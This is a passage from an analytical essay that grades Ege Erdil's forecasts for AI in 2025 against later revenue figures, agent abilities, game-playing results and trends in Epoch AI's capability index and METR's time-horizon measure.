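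The revenue forecasts were the most accurate numbers in the essay, though the annual figure of $12 billion matched OpenAI's own projection. OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* (2026). Erdil's forecast was therefore 8% too low.

OpenAI's revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 can be estimated by subtraction. Reuters' *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (2025) leaves about $8.8 billion for the second half. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes that $10 billion as almost three times the revenue of a year earlier, which implies roughly $3.4–3.6 billion for the third quarter of 2025. That leaves $5.2–5.4 billion for the fourth, so Erdil's forecast of $4.5 billion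 was about 15% too low. The estimate is consistent with the $5.7 billion that The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports for the following quarter.

### What agents could and couldn't do

Booking a restaurant was the simplest task Erdil expected to work. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computer-use systems couldn't yet book a flight properly but probably would be able to by the end of 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that the announcement opened with an animation of the agent booking a trip on Expedia. The same review found that such agents struggled to win users.

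The forecast was that agents would make bookings reliably and without help, and a promotional animation is poor evidence that they could. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that agents still failed about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. Many of those tasks are harder than reserving a table, so agents may have failed less often at restaurant bookings.

Erdil's other two tasks for agents were more laborious. In one, the agent had to chart the rating of the best chess engine on a public ranking list, with at least one point a month since 2015. The list doesn't keep its history in a convenient form, so the agent would have to get old copies of the site from the Internet Archive. In the other, it had to find every company that had filed a quarterly report with the SEC, the US securities regulator, in the last 90 days, had a market value of $10–50 million and held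 more than $10 million in cash. The answers to both tasks can be checked, but a high average on other tasks doesn't show that an agent can do these. Only repeated trials with an agent from 2025 would show whether it could.

Among the tasks Erdil expected to stay out of reach, the evidence is best for games. One task was to play more than 80% of the games released in 2025 on Steam, the main shop for PC games, from start to finish. Erdil also expected agents to struggle with Pokémon games "for some time to come", because a model may have knowledge and still fail to use it. Claude, for example, could explain how to get through Mount Moon, an early cave in Pokémon Red, but got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game.

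Other models got further in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May, and OpenAI's models finished Pokémon Red later in the year, but all of them relied on software built to help them play. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she was "pretty sure" no AI could yet play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without such help or special training. An AI that needs software built for each game is very unlikely to finish most of a year's new releases, especially since it has had far less chance to read about them than about Pokémon.

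Cotra was equally sure that AI could not yet turn a one-paragraph request into a simple visual novel (a story game in which the player picks from a few choices) as good as the worst ones on sale. Erdil had forecast that AI would be unable to make an original game that could earn more than $100,000. That is much harder, so his forecast was very probably right as well.

The other limits are harder to judge. Erdil's repair task was to find out why a virtual machine had no internet connection and fix it through remote desktop access. The video task was to replace the background music using ordinary editing software. Being able to generate a video from a prompt would be little evidence of this ability, since editing requires the agent to operate a complicated program. The compiler forecast also doesn't specify how complete the compiler must be or how much a programmer may help. The repair task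 looks the most likely of the three to have been achievable, because much of the work is reading error messages and typing commands, which models already did well.

### Erdil and the survey forecasters

For comparison, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Erdil's timelines were much longer, and he did not expect full automation of remote work until around 2045.

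| Measure | Survey median | Erdil | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 90% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 75% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% | None | 72.6% |
| Year-end annualised revenue | $16 billion for three companies | $18 billion for OpenAI alone | $30.4 billion for the three, $21.4 billion for OpenAI |

Erdil's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the survey median on software and far less accurate on mathematics, even though he made them at least a month later and knew about o3 and Grok 3. The survey's overall median of 40% on FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but this was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the median was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered after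 the announcement. They had nearly the same information as Erdil, but their median of roughly 50% was much closer to the result than his forecast.

Erdil did better than the survey respondents on revenue. They forecast the combined annualised revenue (December's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Erdil's forecast for OpenAI's last quarter, multiplied by four, gives $18 billion, more than the median respondent expected from all three companies. RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue* puts OpenAI's actual figure at $21.4 billion. The respondents were at a disadvantage because the survey quoted OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was out of date. But even a correct baseline and threefold growth would have given them only about $19 billion for the three companies.

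Cotra, who came third in the survey, also overestimated most of the benchmark scores and badly underestimated revenue. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions about 2025 it checked were too optimistic about AI's abilities, and noted that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish near-term predictions.

### Did agents lag, and did they bring in the money?

OSWorld is the best available test of the claim that agents would lag. It has about 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document or filling in a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. The highest score by an agent rose from 24.5% at the time of the survey to 72.6% at the end of 2025, compared with 72.4% for computer science students. This exceeded the survey's forecast, while results in software and mathematics fell short of Erdil's forecasts.

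Erdil expected agents to make "enormous progress" but remain unimpressive. They exceeded that forecast by matching students on OSWorld. This result also fits Narayanan's emphasis on feedback better than the argument from evolution, because a script can check whether an agent has completed an OSWorld task.

The result is much weaker evidence about coherence over long tasks, because the students needed a median of only about two minutes per task. Agents can also do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface, so the score overstates how well they see and operate a screen. Scores from different dates may not be comparable, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites.

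Results on longer tasks were mixed. By METR's time-horizon measure, the best model at the end of 2025 could complete about half of programming tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. But while a child can finish a Pokémon game, models could do so only with software built to help them play it. Erdil was right that agents would struggle to stay on task in unfamiliar settings over many hours, but he underestimated how useful they would become for shorter jobs and programming.

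The claim about income is harder to test. Combined annualised revenue at the three companies grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, although Erdil had expected the industry's growth to slow slightly. This increase would support the essay's argument only if customers were paying for better agency, and total revenue can't show whether they were.

The clearest case is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By September it was earning more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. That was only about 2% of the $24 billion the three companies added over the year, but Claude Code kept growing after September, and the makers of other programming tools also paid for Anthropic's models. ChatGPT agent, closer to the general assistant Erdil had in mind, attracted little use.

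Claude Code also combines two skills that Erdil's essay put in separate categories. The essay listed programming among the exciting skills that would matter less for revenue, and agency among the dull ones that would matter more, but people pay for a coding agent because it has both. Claude Code supports Erdil's emphasis on agency, since it would have been much less valuable if it couldn't work through many steps unaided, but it doesn't support the forecast that programming would be peripheral to revenue. The evidence that agents bring in income is stronger in 2026, when The Straits Times linked OpenAI's renewed growth to agents that automate customers' work, along with new models and lower prices.

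### Limits that fell in 2026

In 2026, AI gained several abilities that Erdil had expected it to lack at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 with little specially built help, taking about 112,000 steps over several months. A month later, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, as Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence (2026). By August, Cotra thought AI with a good general-purpose agent set-up could probably make a simple visual novel from a short request.

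AI progressed even faster in mathematics. Erdil had expected models to assist mathematicians in 2025 without doing original research. By August 2026, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had confirmed them.

Other limits lasted longer. In August, agents could play the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire 2, but even with software built specially for it, they won only 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. Cotra also found no sign that an AI had organised a wedding from start to finish, and was unsure whether one could manage a child's birthday party.

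## Whether measured progress sped up, and when

Individual benchmarks are poor guides to the pace of progress because models soon score near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts a benchmark's useful life at one to three years. To compare GPT-4 with a model from late 2025, researchers need either to combine many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, or to use a single scale that covers both models, as METR's time horizon does.

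### How the two measures work

The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI developed with researchers at Google DeepMind. It gives each model one number, for ability, and each benchmark two, for its difficulty and for how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones (its slope). A model's expected score is then:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

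Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI adjusts all the numbers together until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test still share a scale, because other models took tests in common with both. The index combined nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

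METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It timed skilled people on more than a hundred software and research tasks, lasting from one second to 16 hours. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person an hour. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers usually measure their pace in doublings.

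### A break in 2024

In December 2025 Epoch AI checked whether the index had begun rising at a different pace. Using 149 models released over four years, it fitted two connected straight lines to the record score over time. The best fit had the lines meeting on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. METR's time horizon showed a similar change, growing about 40% faster from October 2024.

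The size and date of the break are both uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold (a 90% interval), and the break fell between March 2023 and August 2024. The comparison favoured two lines over one in 80–90% of the samples, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra complexity.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a harder test. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve only to models released before a cut-off, then scored how well it predicted the models of the following six months. They repeated this, moving the cut-off forward one model at a time. A flexible curve can always fit past data, but it scores well on this test only if it also predicts later models.

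They applied the test to four measures: the index, the time horizon, a combined mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed clear acceleration. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study can't establish whether the pace rose once or was still rising.

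WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers hadn't aimed their reasoning training at those conditions. But it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to reliably detect a change in the trend.

Epoch AI updated the estimate in September 2026 and found that the best score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

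### Too early for the new clusters

All these dates come before Erdil's essay. The latest date in Epoch AI's interval for the index, August 2024, is six months before the essay and before any developer had released a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute.

Those models did arrive, but Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 never held the record on the index. In the December 2025 version, Grok 3 scored 138.7 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.2, both below the 142.3 that OpenAI's o1 had already reached. Gemini 3 Pro, which held the record at the end of 2025, may be an exception, but Google has not disclosed how much compute it used.

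Reasoning training explains the speedup better, but it doesn't explain the first few months either. The 6 points a year for non-reasoning models averages two different periods. In the September 2026 data, their best score rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months, and GPT-4.5's much larger training run contributed less than 2 of those. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were improving quickly with roughly the same training compute as earlier models, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model. Better data and methods are the obvious candidates. Some of these models may also have had early forms of the same reinforcement learning, since reasoning and non-reasoning models aren't clearly separated.

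The lull Erdil set out to explain was real, but it had largely ended by spring 2024. When his essay came out, AI had already been improving quickly for about ten months.

The straight line for reasoning models also makes it unlikely that progress sped up a second time in 2025, when the new clusters came into use. But if each further gain from reasoning training takes much more compute, as Ord's figures imply, developers may have needed those clusters just to keep up the pace they had reached in late 2024.

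### Was 2025 faster than 2023 and 2024?

The table uses the scores and time horizons that Epoch AI published in December 2025. Each row gives the best result by any model released up to the end of that year.

| Year | Index at year end | Gain in points | Time horizon at year end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 118.6 | – | 0.6 minutes | – |
| 2023 | 125.8 | 7.2 | 8.6 minutes | 14× |
| 2024 | 142.3 | 16.5 | 39 minutes | 4.6× |
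| 2025 | 154.0 | 11.7 | 289 minutes | 7.4× |

Progress in 2025 was the second fastest of the three years on both measures. The index rose faster in 2024, and the time horizon grew faster in 2023. The 2023 figures are the least reliable, because the time horizon for 2022 comes from a version of GPT-3.5 released in September 2023, used in place of the original, and Epoch AI warns against relying on index scores from before 2023.

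Whether 2024 or 2025 had faster progress also depends on single models. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024. If it had waited until January, the index would show a gain of 10.6 points in 2024 and 17.6 in 2025, matching the speed-up Erdil predicted in his title. The time-horizon comparison depends just as heavily on Claude Opus 4.5, which has an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval of 109 to 1,225. The next-best model of 2025 had a horizon of 162 minutes. Using that figure instead, the time horizon grew 4.1-fold in 2025, slightly slower than in 2024.

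Comparing the periods before and after the essay avoids the problem with o1's date. The record on the index rose by 15.0 points in the ten months before the essay and 11.7 in the ten months after it. Erdil's bolder claim, that the ten months after the essay would bring more progress than the whole period since GPT-4, was wrong on this measure, because the index had already gained 16.5 points since GPT-4. The claim that the pace would rise above its two-year average was correct. Using Erdil's periods of 24 months before the essay and 10 months after it, the index went from gaining 0.69 points a month to gaining 1.17, which is 1.7 times as fast. Erdil's assumptions implied 2.7 times as fast, if index points are a fair substitute for doublings of efficiency.

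Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. The index, for example, is based on a logistic curve, which counts going from 90% to 99% on any one benchmark as slightly more ability than going from 50% to 90%. The time horizon is even more sensitive to how one counts. Measured in doublings, it grew about 1.3 times as fast in 2025 as in 2024. Measured in minutes, it grew eight times as fast, by 250 minutes instead of 31. Neither way of counting is wrong, so a claim that AI "accelerated" needs to include the scale.

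### Leech's doubts about 2025

In an editorial for an annual review of AI safety research, Gavin Leech judged that AI gained new abilities more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, when progress was extraordinarily fast. He thought models had become much more impressive but not proportionally more useful. In his view, they improved at what developers had trained them for, including programming and vision, but not hugely at anything else.

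Leech also thought that much of the measured gain was illusory, for four reasons: test questions leak into training data, developers tune models to particular benchmarks, developers train models intensively on a narrow set of popular tasks, and some people cheat. With low confidence, Leech attributed a fifth of the apparent progress to each of these causes and the remaining fifth to a real increase in general ability.

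That would drastically lower the estimate of how much progress was made, but it wouldn't necessarily change the comparison between years. If benchmark scores were inflated by the same proportion in 2024 and 2025, their ratio would stay the same. The comparison would flatter 2025 only if inflation had grown, which is plausible because reasoning training made it easier to target tasks with checkable answers.

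Leech also listed a good deal of evidence on the other side. The index and the time horizon were among the three measures Leech distrusted least, and Leech read them as showing that progress in 2025 was about as fast as in any earlier period, or faster. Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from 4% to 12%. Leech had begun using language models for real work only in May 2025, mainly because they had become better at searching the web. Leech cited a hasty poll as evidence that others had made the same switch that year, and valued the poll above any benchmark. Public models may also have lagged behind what was possible, since developers kept some of their strongest systems unreleased and served cheaper versions to customers.

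One of Leech's explanations for the conflicting evidence is that progress had become narrower. If developers were concentrating on the skills needed to automate AI research, programming scores would rise sharply while most users noticed little.

### The trend in late 2026

By November 2026 the index may have risen above its trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Epoch AI's September trend, extended to that date, gives 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174.

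Part of the gap may come from a change in the scale. Epoch AI had just switched to a Bayesian method, mainly to get better estimates of uncertainty (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. But GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 in November, though new test results may have contributed. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar three-point rise, its lead over the trend shrinks from six points to three, well within the normal scatter. On the new scale, Fable 5.2 scores 5 points above Astra, which came out about two months earlier, while the trend would predict a rise of 2 or 3 points over that period. Fable 5.2 is a single data point, as Bogaart and colleagues point out.

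Growth in the time horizon has sped up by more than Epoch AI's figure of 40%. METR revised its tasks in early 2026, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which shortens the doubling time from 7.6 months to 3.6. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training took up a large share of developers' compute. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update found some abilities still improving exponentially.

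These growth rates are more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A second break may also have occurred at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's scores on its own capability index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI's help with research probably caused much of this, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered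 most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even if the estimate is right, this speed-up began less than three months before Erdil's deadline, and Erdil's calculation did not include AI speeding up its own development.

### Mathematics, programming and everything else

The evidence for acceleration comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledged the same limitation in METR's time-horizon measure, whose original tasks were all software engineering or research.

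METR's 2026 update tried to correct for this by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models did much worse when the work called for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the group's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of employees.

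These results show that models are weaker at such work, but they don't measure how fast models are improving at it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers some evidence on the pace, from figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from index scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This record covers only four months at one company, and messy office work is hard to time, but it is the most direct evidence so far that benchmarks overstate the speed-up in ordinary work.
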